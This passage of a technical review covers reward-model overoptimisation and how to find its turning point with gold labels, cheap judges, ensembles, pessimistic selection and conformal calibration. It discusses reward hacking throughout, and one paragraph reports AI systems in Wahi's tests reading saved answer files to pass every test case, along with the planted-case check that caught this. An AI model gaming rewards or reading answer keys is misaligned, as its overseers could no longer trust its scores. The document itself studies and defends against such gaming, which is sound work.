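For the general policy, replacing true answers with the gold model changed r² by at most 0.006 across all 16 designs. For the specialised policy the difference reached 0.11, but the same design came out best. These results are encouraging for studies that use a gold model to compare proxies, but similar r² values don't show that the two gold curves turn at the same point. Kim and colleagues also chose their gold model because it was the best at picking correct answers out of 64, a test that can't be run on tasks without an answer key.

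RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, applies the first design in the table to mathematics. The design predicted almost nothing, partly because the right and wrong solutions differed in ways unrelated to correctness, such as length. The right solutions, written by humans, averaged 219 tokens (word fragments), and the wrong ones, written by machines, averaged 407, so a reward model could do well by preferring short answers. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* also reports that RewardBench scores correlate only weakly with the results of optimisation, and recommends comparing each right solution with several wrong ones. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. It recommends spending a fixed labelling budget on more responses per prompt rather than on more prompts.

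A good benchmark takes much less work than a full curve. The last design in the table needs only six solutions per problem, or 3,000 in all. But with at most 14 reward models behind each figure, an r² of 0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.94. Matching γ as closely as possible also doesn't guarantee the best prediction of performance after reinforcement learning. One design with an r² close to 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for that performance, while another design exceeded 0.83. A developer can use a benchmark score to help choose between reward models, but not to decide how hard to optimise against the one they choose.

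### Stretching gold labels with a cheap judge

Since judge scores cost so little, a developer might collect thousands of them at every checkpoint and skip the gold labels, but this can mislead even when the judge is accurate. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the developer scores each checkpoint by how often it agrees with the judge. An early checkpoint gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so it agrees with the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that both get wrong. A later checkpoint gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so it agrees on only 85. Accuracy has risen from 85% to 95%, but the judge's score has fallen from 95% to 85%, so the developer would wrongly place a turning point between the two checkpoints.

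Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal happens whenever a judge scores yes-or-no classifiers that are correct on every item the judge gets correct. They also show that an inaccurate judge can still rank models well. In one experiment, a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its errors at random, left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

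A developer can correct a judge with a small number of gold labels. The method, called prediction-powered inference, works as follows:

1. Have the judge score a large number of outputs from the policy, and take the average.
2. Buy gold labels for a random sample of the policy's outputs, and have the judge score these too.
3. Find the judge's average error on the sample, and add the correction to the average from step 1.

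For example, suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. On a sample of 200 with gold labels, it passes 79%, but only 70% of the sample is good. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate is 71%. This estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is, because the sample measures the bias.

A poor judge can still add more noise than it removes. The solution is to give the judge's scores less weight when they correlate weakly with the gold labels. Let r be that correlation, n the number of gold labels and N the number of additional outputs that only the judge scores. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

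(variance from gold labels alone) × [ 1 − r² × N / (N + n) ]

With unlimited judge scores, the bracket shrinks to 1 − r². Ten judge scores for every gold label already provide 91% of the possible saving. In the earlier example, testing ten checkpoints took 15,700 labels. With unlimited judge scores, the numbers become:

| Correlation between judge and truth (r) | Share of labels still needed | Labels for ten checkpoints |
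|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 14,300 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 11,800 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 8,000 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 3,000 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 310 |

For yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better with the same data. The correction must also be measured again at each checkpoint, because a judge's bias can differ greatly between policies. The judge should not be the proxy the policy was optimised against. Once nearly every output gets a high proxy score, that score barely helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones, so r is close to zero and the saving disappears.

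A judge's rate of agreement with human labels is a poor guide to how many labels it saves, though people often use it to justify the judge. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 85% of good outputs and 85% of bad ones, so it agrees with the truth 85% of the time whatever the mix. When half of the outputs are bad, it saves 49% of the gold labels. When one in ten is bad, it saves 26%. When one in a hundred is bad, and the judge's false alarms far outnumber the real failures, it saves only 4%.

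### Why a judge no better than the policy saves at most half

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that a judge no more accurate than the model it judges saves at most half of the gold labels, however many judge scores the developer collects. They assume that scores are yes or no, that the developer labels a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the model succeeds. The limit on savings follows because r² is at most 0.5 under these conditions.

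For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge also gives 90 correct verdicts. The most informative such judge catches all 10 of the model's failures. Its 10 mistakes are then all rejections of good answers, so half of its 20 rejections are wrong. Its r² is 0.44. If the model and judge are both right 99% of the time, r² rises to 0.495, but it never passes 0.5 when the two are equally accurate.

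This is the best case, and similar models can do much worse. If the judge and the model answer yes-or-no questions and the judge is right only where the model is also right, r² is at most 1/9 and the developer needs at most 11% fewer labels. If the judge instead makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, each gold label can be worth up to 2/ε labels, so a judge with a tenth of the model's mistakes could reduce the labels needed by up to a factor of 20.

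The experiments fit the theory. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible saving in labels exceeded half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. On a test of chat answers with GPT-4 as the judge, the saving came close to half for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below half when the judge was weaker than the model. Dorner and colleagues note that the earlier studies they review rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%, which corresponds to saving a third of them.

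A developer may be able to get around the limit if judging is much easier than doing the task, or if there is enough data to train a specialised judge. The developer can also divide the outputs into groups and apply the correction within each, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some topics. This helped little on MMLU, where the saving stayed below half in all 57 subjects when GPT-4 judged two stronger models.

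Locating a turning point requires comparing checkpoints, and some of a judge's errors on two checkpoints can cancel out. Dorner and colleagues derive weights that use this, but the weights differ between pairs of checkpoints, so the results can be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A.

The theorem applies equally to human labellers. If a crowd of non-experts is less accurate than the model, their labels reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half. On tasks where a policy performs as well as any available judge, the developer still has to buy most of the expert labels, and expert labels tend to cost the most on these tasks.

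### Assuming limits on the judge's errors

A method can save more than half if the developer already knows something about the judge's errors. Let A be the judge's false-alarm rate, the share of good outputs it flags as failures, and F its false-accept rate. Then

share flagged = A + (1 − F − A) × (failure rate)

If the developer knew A and F exactly, they could solve this equation for the failure rate using judge scores alone. With r = 0.7 and ten judge-only scores per gold label, knowing A and F exactly would make each gold label worth about six, compared with 1.8 under prediction-powered inference. Most of the gold labels therefore go towards learning how the judge errs.

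Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, assume only that each error rate lies within a range. They calculate both ranges from the gold labels, then find the failure rate, and the error rates within those ranges, that best explain all the data. The ranges keep the method from settling on implausible error rates when there are few labels, and they narrow as more labels arrive.

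In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as prediction-powered inference, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the error by up to 30%, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. These savings are useful, but the cost of labelling stays at the same order of magnitude.

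The method's estimates are not guaranteed to be right on average. If the true error rates lie outside the assumed ranges, collecting more data will not correct the estimate. Errors in the assumed false-alarm rate do the most damage when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are failures, and the judge has a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% false-accept rate, so it flags 5.75% of outputs. A developer who believes the false-alarm rate is 4% will estimate a failure rate of 2.3%, more than double the true rate. An error of one percentage point in the false-accept rate barely changes the estimate.

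Measuring the ranges once, on the reference policy, and reusing them at every checkpoint would save the most labels, but it assumes that optimisation doesn't change the judge's error rates. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study, the reward model agreed with labellers much less often on the optimised policy's summaries. Shen and colleagues leave the transfer of error rates between tasks to future work.

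### How a held-out evaluator wears out

Even a perfect set of gold labels becomes misleading if the developer keeps using it to make choices. When the developer picks the option with the highest score, as in early stopping, luck has usually inflated that score.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, give a general limit on the resulting bias:

inflation of the chosen score ≤ σ √(2I / n)

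Here σ is the spread of a single label, n is the number of labels behind each score, and I is the information, in nats, that the choice reveals about the noise in the scores. If the developer would choose the same checkpoint with any other set of labels, I is zero. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the choice depends entirely on luck and I is log 10, or 2.3 nats. In that case, when each score has a standard error of 5 points, the bound is 10.7 points, compared with a true inflation of 7.7 points from the early-stopping example.

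The bound has the same form as the σ√(2K) limit on the gain from a KL budget of K nats, and the same inequality proves both. Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score is a form of optimisation, with the held-out labels as the proxy.

Choosing a checkpoint by its gold score inflates that score more when the candidates are close in quality. Suppose one of the ten checkpoints is so much better that it would score highest 99 times out of 100, with the others equally likely to win the rest. Then I is below 0.08 nats and the bound falls to about 2 points. Near the top of a smooth gold curve, neighbouring checkpoints are almost equally good, so searching for the turning point inflates scores most there. The r² of the best of Kim and colleagues' benchmarks may be inflated in the same way, because it is the highest of 16 calculated from the same few reward models.

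Reusing the same labels does more harm when each choice depends on earlier results. An optimiser can try many small changes, keep those that raise the held-out score, and combine them into a policy whose score includes all of their chance gains. After k such tests on n labels, the error can grow as large as σ√(k/n), ignoring constants. With 1,000 labels, the scores could become meaningless after about 1,000 tests. This is the worst case, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the labels will usually do less damage.

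Wahi's attempt to calibrate a judge of code quality suggests how large the effect can be. With instructions tuned on 15 code directories that engineers had scored, the judge reached 80% agreement with the scores on those 15 but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. That implies about 41% on the 39 directories outside the tuning set. Some of the gap may have another cause, because a model tuned to imitate the engineers scored those 39.

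Labels can also leak literally. In some of Wahi's early tests, the systems could read files on the computer that ran them, and they found saved results containing the expected answers. One system passed all 47 cases in a contract test, but only 68.1% when it could no longer read the files. Wahi noticed the leak because one case's answer key mistakenly required the system to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no genuine analysis would do. Wahi now deliberately plants impossible cases like this, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

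A judge can go out of date even without a leak, because developers often train small judges on examples from existing models, and newer models may write differently. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes future-proofing in its assessment of such judges.

### Slowing the wear

Fresh labels for the chosen checkpoint eliminate this bias. A developer who used 100 labels on each of ten checkpoints needs only 100 more to score the winner as precisely as before.

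When fresh labels are too expensive, the developer can limit how much information each use reveals. Russo and Zou suggest setting an information budget in advance and stopping when it runs out. By their bound, the budget for a tolerable inflation of β is

I ≤ n β² / (2σ²)

With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, σ is at most 0.5. A developer who can tolerate 5 points of inflation can use 5 nats, enough to choose among about 150 equally good checkpoints. Tolerating only 2 points leaves 0.8 nats, barely enough to choose between two. For the same tolerance, four times as many labels allow four times as many nats.

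Wahi's optimiser sees only the pass rate on the held-out cases, not which ones failed. With 19 held-out cases, the pass rate reveals at most log 20, or 3 nats, while the full list of results could reveal 13. In Wahi's largest test, with 100 cases, the optimiser raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, so the evidence is weaker than the similar percentages suggest. For test suites with fewer than 20 cases, Wahi doesn't hold any out.

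Adding random noise to each reported score also slows the wear, because the optimiser learns less about chance variation in the labels. Russo and Zou show that, with the right amount of noise, the error after k questions grows only as σk^(1/4)/√n. After 100 questions this is about a third of the worst case without noise, again leaving out constants. However, the added noise makes early answers less precise.

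The developer can instead pick checkpoints at random, with probabilities that rise with their scores, much like soft best-of-n. In Russo and Zou's simulations, this reduced the bias considerably. It lost almost no accuracy when the real differences between candidates were large, but picked the better candidates less often when the differences were moderate.

The last safeguard is a set of gold labels that nobody looks at until the end. It gives an unbiased score for the policy the developer has decided to release, but only once. If the score is disappointing and the developer chooses another checkpoint, the labels have influenced that choice, so the next candidate needs a new set.

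## Uncertainty estimates: can the proxy report its own limits

Gold labels are expensive, and a fixed set becomes less reliable with reuse. Finding a reward model's validity range would be much cheaper if the model supplied an error estimate with every score. The developer could then optimise hard where the estimated error was small and hold back where it was large, without buying new labels.

A reward model already gives something like an uncertainty estimate, because it predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one output to another. But a prediction of 60% is ambiguous. Labellers may split 60 to 40, in which case more data would not change the prediction, or the model may have seen too few similar outputs to do better. Only uncertainty from a lack of data, called epistemic uncertainty, is a sign that the score itself may be wrong.

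### Combining several reward models

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and see where their scores disagree. The models often start from the same pretrained language model and differ only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. Researchers hope the scores will agree on familiar outputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones.

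The developer still needs a single score to optimise. One option is the mean of the members' scores. A more cautious option is the minimum, which protects against overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. A third is the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose three reward models score output A at 9, 7 and 2, and output B at 6, 5 and 4. The variance is 8.67 for A and 0.67 for B.

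| Rule | Output A | Output B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 | B |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 5.1 | 4.9 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.7 | 4.7 | B |

The variance rule switches from A to B at λ = 0.125. If the true qualities are 2 for A and 5 for B, switching to B gains 3 points, but if A's true quality is 7, switching loses 2 points. If all three models had scored A at 9, every rule would have picked A, even if its true quality were low.

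The scores also need a common zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) point out that comparisons between two answers to the same prompt fix only the difference between their scores, so each model can add its own constant for each prompt. This doesn't affect which output has the highest mean, but it can make the minimum meaningless. They solved the problem with a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

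### Early experiments with ensembles

The first test on language reward models was discouraging. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles on the Reddit summary comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues. They used a reward model trained on all the human data as the labeller, so that they could measure the ensembles' errors exactly. They checked whether each ensemble's members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, so even the largest ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

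Gleave and Irving also tried using disagreement to decide which comparisons people should label. At each step, the method looked at 16 random comparisons and requested a label for the one on which the ensemble members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons. The method might do better with new pairs than with the existing ones it chose from, and summarisation is a narrow task. But they suspected the more basic problem was that the members made similar mistakes because they all came from one pretrained model.

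Even a weak uncertainty signal might be useful during optimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) trained ensembles of five small reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on comparisons labelled by a gold model with 7 billion. Some runs flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold reward still peaked and then fell when selection used the ensemble's mean score, but not when it used the minimum score or penalised variance.

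Overoptimisation was harder to control in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold reward. The ensemble's members also disagreed more when the policy exploited the ensemble. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the variance rule.

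These results probably overstate how well ensembles work. Randomly flipped labels contain no pattern that all five members could learn, whereas real labellers share preferences, such as a liking for long answers, that would bias all five in the same direction. The researchers also chose λ and each method's KL penalty using the gold reward, although a wide range of λ values worked about equally well.

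Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test the suspicion about shared pretraining directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. On ordinary validation data, all 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best.

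In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, ensembles with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy 90% of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 85.3% for single models. Averaging the models' scores usually worked as well as any other rule for combining them. Cautious rules did slightly better on summaries only when the reward models were small, which may explain why they looked so valuable in the experiments with 44-million-parameter reward models.

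But some errors survived in every ensemble. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, but the policy can move far from the training data, to a region where all the members make the same wrong extrapolation.

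### Why averaging reaches a floor

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose each of m reward models has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation c. The variance of their average is

s² ( c + (1 − c)/m )

Adding models shrinks only the second term. At c = 0.5, the variance never falls below half its original value, however many models the developer trains. A bias common to all the models doesn't shrink, and if it favours some outputs, such as long ones, optimisation will exploit it.

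Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compare this with the disagreement that a developer would observe. If the models have no separate offsets of their own, the expected variance between members is s²(1 − c)(1 − 1/m). With five models and s² = 1, this gives:

| Error correlation (c) | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
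| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The two columns always add up to s² because disagreement is the part of the error that averaging removes. For a given s², an ensemble with less disagreement therefore has a less reliable mean. A developer who knew s² could subtract the disagreement from it to find the remaining error, but measuring s² requires gold labels.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores can overcome this limitation. Suppose every model gives long answers an extra point. Either long answers really are a point better, or all the models share an error. The scores are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them can distinguish the two. An ensemble can reveal errors its members don't share, but detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise. This also casts doubt on Gleave and Irving's suggestion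 that ensembles of thousands of models might give adequate uncertainty estimates, since extra members of the same kind would only measure the same disagreement more precisely.

### What an ensemble can guarantee

Averaging still allows more optimisation. Let v be a bound on the variance of the ensemble's average error, in a sense that also requires light tails. After removing any constant offset for the prompt, Afrin and Shihab show that in best-of-n

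expected overstatement of the winner ≤ √(2v log n)

With c = 0.5, five models reduce v to 0.6 of its value for a single model. The ensemble then has the same bound at about n = 2,150 as a single model has at n = 100. With an unlimited number of such models, the ensemble would have that bound at n = 10,000.

The same paper gives twice this amount as an upper bound on the quality lost by not picking the best candidate. Neither bound locates the turning point, because both rise steadily with n. The bound on lost quality is also very loose, since the average loss never exceeded 12% of it in simulations with normally distributed errors. The guarantee extends to searches that adapt to earlier scores only if the errors remain equally well behaved at each step, and Afrin and Shihab say it does not cover policy training that breaks this condition.

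Light tails are hard to verify too. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from a Student's t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which looks almost normal. The gold reward kept rising up to best-of-512, the largest setting they tried, even though under their theory it must eventually return to the reference policy's average.

On real models, the gains from averaging were modest. When Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three model families, the averaged error varied about as much as it would with 1.5 independent models. By the formula above, the average correlation between the models' errors was a little over 0.5, so an unlimited number of similar models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The true figure could be somewhat better, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any noise in that model looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

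They also tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and at least one answer was right for 44 of them. Selecting by the mean of the five scores gave a right answer 12 times, the best single model 9 times, and the minimum and the variance rule 13 times each. With so few successes, the differences between rules mean little. Averaged over all the possible groups, five models beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

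Gold labels could in principle turn the bound into a certificate for a particular ensemble. Afrin and Shihab tried this with 80 pairs of answers to mathematics problems. They estimated the error variance at about 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so the certificate ruled nothing out. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to the size of the estimate would take about 100,000 pairs, or 200,000 gold labels. Producing that many labels is easy with an answer key, but would take people more than 16,000 hours at five minutes a label.

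It is still unclear whether disagreement can at least help choose training data. In a pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained policies on preference data selected for high disagreement, but three training runs per method were too few to show a benefit or rule one out.

### Pessimistic selection

Pessimism means lowering a score that might be wrong. The minimum and variance rules do this, but they use disagreement to find the doubtful scores. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses rarity instead. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's outputs. An output that the reference policy produces with probability p contributes p times its squared error to ε², so its score can be wrong by at most ε/√p, which is fairly small for common outputs but can be large for rare ones.

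Their method works as follows:

1. Draw outputs from the reference policy and score them with the proxy.
2. Give each output the weight (score − t)/β, or zero if this is negative. The developer chooses β, and the method sets t so that the weights average 1.
3. Draw fresh outputs, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

For example, suppose four equally likely outputs score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.2, t is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the method returns the top output 75% of the time and the next one 25% of the time. With β = 0.1 it always returns the top output, and with β = 0.4 it does so 53% of the time. When scores run from 0 to 1, no output can become more than about 1/β times as common as it was before. That limit doesn't depend on the number of candidates, n, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

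The guarantee depends on coverage, meaning how often the reference policy already writes good outputs. Huang and colleagues measure this with a number C, which averages the ratio of a good policy's probabilities to the reference policy's over the good policy's outputs. If good outputs make up one in a thousand of the reference policy's outputs, a policy that writes only those has C = 1,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall from the good policy is at most

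best-of-n: C/n + ε√n

pessimistic selection: ε√C, when β = ε/√C

In the best-of-n formula, a larger n makes the candidates more likely to include a good output, but also more likely to include one that the proxy badly overrates. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the two terms balance at n = 100, where each is 0.1. Pessimistic selection reduces the shortfall to about 0.03. In the worst case, no method that relies on the proxy and the reference policy can do better than a constant multiple of ε√C. If good outputs are one in a thousand, ε√C rises to 0.32, and if they are one in a million, it is too large to guarantee anything.

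In experiments on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of pessimistic selection stayed almost level. But that accuracy depended considerably on β, and the ideal β depends on both C and ε. So choosing the strength of the method requires gold labels, as it does with HedgeTune.

Estimating ε can also take surprisingly many labels. A proxy that is perfect except for overrating one output in 10,000 by the full range has ε = 0.01. A developer who labelled 1,000 random outputs would miss the fault 90% of the time and conclude that ε was zero. Ruling out such a fault takes about 30,000 labels, by the earlier rule for rare failures.

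Even the theoretical case for pessimism depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses the win rate in pairwise comparisons instead of average gold reward. It proves that, under mild conditions, properly tuned best-of-n is then optimal and the earlier approaches are not. Best-of-n can still overoptimise in this setting, so the paper proposes a variant that provably does not. Block also co-wrote the 2025 paper and, with Yu and Wu, *From Curiosity to Caution*, which presents another pessimistic method for best-of-n as a remedy for reward hacking.

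### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a modest number of gold labels to put an error margin on any proxy. Suppose a developer wants a margin that holds 90% of the time. They label 99 outputs, work out how much the proxy overrates each one, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The 90th error is the margin. A new output's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is no larger than the margin. Subtracting the margin from the proxy score gives a lower limit on the gold reward.

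An error margin needs more labels if it must also cover rare errors. One that holds 90% of the time needs at least 9, while one that holds 99.99% of the time needs at least 9,999.

The argument requires the new output to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which means that swapping them would not change any probabilities. Optimisation violates this condition. If the margin fails only for the 10% of the reference policy's outputs with the highest proxy scores, best-of-10 will return one of them 65% of the time. The developer could label best-of-10 winners instead, which restores the guarantee for best-of-10 on similar prompts, but would need new labels after changing n or retraining the policy.

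A change of task has a similar effect. Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, use conformal calibration to decide how many answers a model should generate for each training problem. Their method builds a set of likely answers that should contain the correct one 88% of the time. They calibrated it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then tested it on other tasks:

| Test problems | Sets containing the correct answer |
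|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% |
| Algebra problems from the MATH benchmark | 83.6% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 70.4% |

The miss rate rose from 12.1% to 29.6%. These figures are for answers rather than reward scores, but a margin on a reward score needs the same condition. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that the success rate falls by no more than the statistical distance between the two kinds of task, apart from a small correction. All their results were within this limit. However, they estimated the distance from a few features, such as solve rate and shared vocabulary. Tasks can match on those features and still differ in ways that matter, so the estimate is not a guarantee.

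They also recalibrate every 50 training steps, with 200 problems. This takes little extra work because the correct answers stay the same as the policy changes. If people had to judge each output, six recalibrations would take 1,200 new labels. *Coverage You Can Steer* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning that designs neural networks for particular hardware, points out that the distribution of candidates keeps moving as the policy improves. Periodic recalibration therefore lags behind and provides no guarantee between recalibrations.

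Another repair is to give more weight to the labelled outputs that resemble what the current policy writes. *Range-GRPO* (2026) does this to build conformal intervals for a model judge's scores during training. The weights depend on how much more likely each output is under the new conditions than under the old ones, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies estimating these ratios as a major practical obstacle. If only the policy has changed, a developer with both versions can calculate the ratios exactly, but after a large change almost all the weight may fall on a handful of labels. If the tasks have also changed, the developer has to estimate how likely each new kind of task is, and no weighting can help with tasks that are missing from the labelled set.

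## Why ground truth gets scarcer on many harder tasks

Every method so far for finding a turning point uses gold labels. Most of the examples have assumed that a person needs about five minutes per label, which is far too optimistic for many harder tasks. How hard it is to get a usable label depends on how long an expert takes to reach a verdict, how many people can judge, how long they must wait for the outcome, and how often the verdict is wrong.

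### Expert time

*EuroExec*, the test of executive decisions, reports how long it takes to grade long answers. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions based on cases they had worked on. Six language models answered each question, and two experts graded every answer against a general rubric and a checklist specific to the question. An expert needed about five hours to grade six answers, and the study took more than 4,000 hours. At about 50 minutes per answer, the 1,570 labels per setting in the earlier example would take 1,300 hours instead of 130, or 2,600 with two graders.

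EuroExec needed fewer labels because its models differed a lot. In a typical random sample, 100 questions were enough to separate each model from the next in the ranking. The smallest gap between neighbours was 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and checkpoints on either side of a turning point may differ by much less. Detecting a gap a tenth as large would take about 100 times as many questions, or roughly 33,000 hours of grading for two checkpoints with two graders.

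Writing hard questions takes time too. EuroExec had to revise each question or its checklist until a small language model satisfied no more than 60% of the checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. As models improve, this kind of filter will reject more questions.

Grading a whole research project takes longer still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave an AI agent six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question. The papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

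Each review took days, so Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. The reviews explained in detail what had gone wrong, but they provided only two gold labels, both rejections. From these, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the agent's acceptance rate is below 78%.

### A small pool of judges

A developer with enough money can buy more expert hours only if enough experts exist. EuroExec's organisers screened CVs and interviewed candidates, and found 10 to 14 experts in each of four business fields. Kirgis and colleagues wanted reviewers who had spent months on exactly the same question, which left only the papers' own authors. These authors were the best-informed judges, but they may not have been impartial, because they knew that an AI had written the submissions and could have preferred their own approach.

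Conference submissions can outgrow the pool of qualified reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues describe how rapid growth in submissions has led conferences to assign papers automatically, often to reviewers who lack experience in the subject. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees reached opposite decisions on roughly one paper in four, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected around half of the accepted papers. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time, so the observed agreement of roughly 75% is only about 12 percentage points better than chance.

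The pool of graders also changes over time, which can change the results. In EuroExec, the full pool put the top model's solve rate at 56.9% and the runner-up's at 51.3%, but the ten harshest graders could not clearly separate the two. A developer who switches graders between checkpoints could mistake a difference between graders for a difference between policies. Having the new graders score some of the old outputs would reveal this, but it requires more labels.

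### Waiting for the outcome

Sometimes nobody can give a reliable verdict yet. For instance, the value of a research idea may only become clear after others have built on it. *TastyBench* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations in the first 15 months after publication. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had language models write research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026.

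Researchers can wait for outcomes instead of using experts' time. Once the 2026 papers were out, Zhong and colleagues could score more than 90,000 proposals, far more than any panel could read. But these outcomes are also proxies for an idea's value. Citations partly reflect a topic's popularity, and a good proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 counts as a miss.

A late label may also describe a policy that the developer no longer uses. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently models use computing time in AI research experiments and found that the efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace continued, a label that took 15 months would describe a model five doublings behind the current one. Such labels can help a developer choose better proxies for future models, but they arrive too late to help decide when to stop the current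 training run.

### What a wrong verdict costs

Suppose an expert's yes-or-no verdict is right with probability q, whether the output is good or bad. If a share p of the outputs is good, the expert will approve

share approved = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) p

The measured difference in quality between two checkpoints therefore shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with its inverse square, so it rises in proportion to 1/(2q − 1)². The table applies this to a gap of 5 percentage points between two pass rates near 50%, which takes about 1,570 perfect labels at each setting to detect.

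| Chance that a verdict is right (q) | Labels needed, relative to perfect verdicts | Labels at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1,570 |
| 0.95 | 1.2 | 1,940 |
| 0.87 | 1.8 | 2,870 |
| 0.77 | 3.4 | 5,380 |
| 0.68 | 7.7 | 12,100 |
| 0.60 | 25 | 39,200 |

A drop in q from 0.95 to 0.77 multiplies the number of labels needed by about 2.8. That number rises very steeply below about q = 0.7, and at q = 0.5 the verdicts carry no information.

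A developer might ask three experts about each output and take the majority verdict. If the experts' errors are independent, this raises q from 0.77 to 0.87. But it triples the number of verdicts per output and reduces the number of outputs needed by less than half. When the aim is to compare averages, the extra verdicts are therefore more useful on new outputs.

Each verdict matters more when failures are rare. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean outputs. An expert who is wrong 5% of the time would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them, and someone would have to check each of those again.

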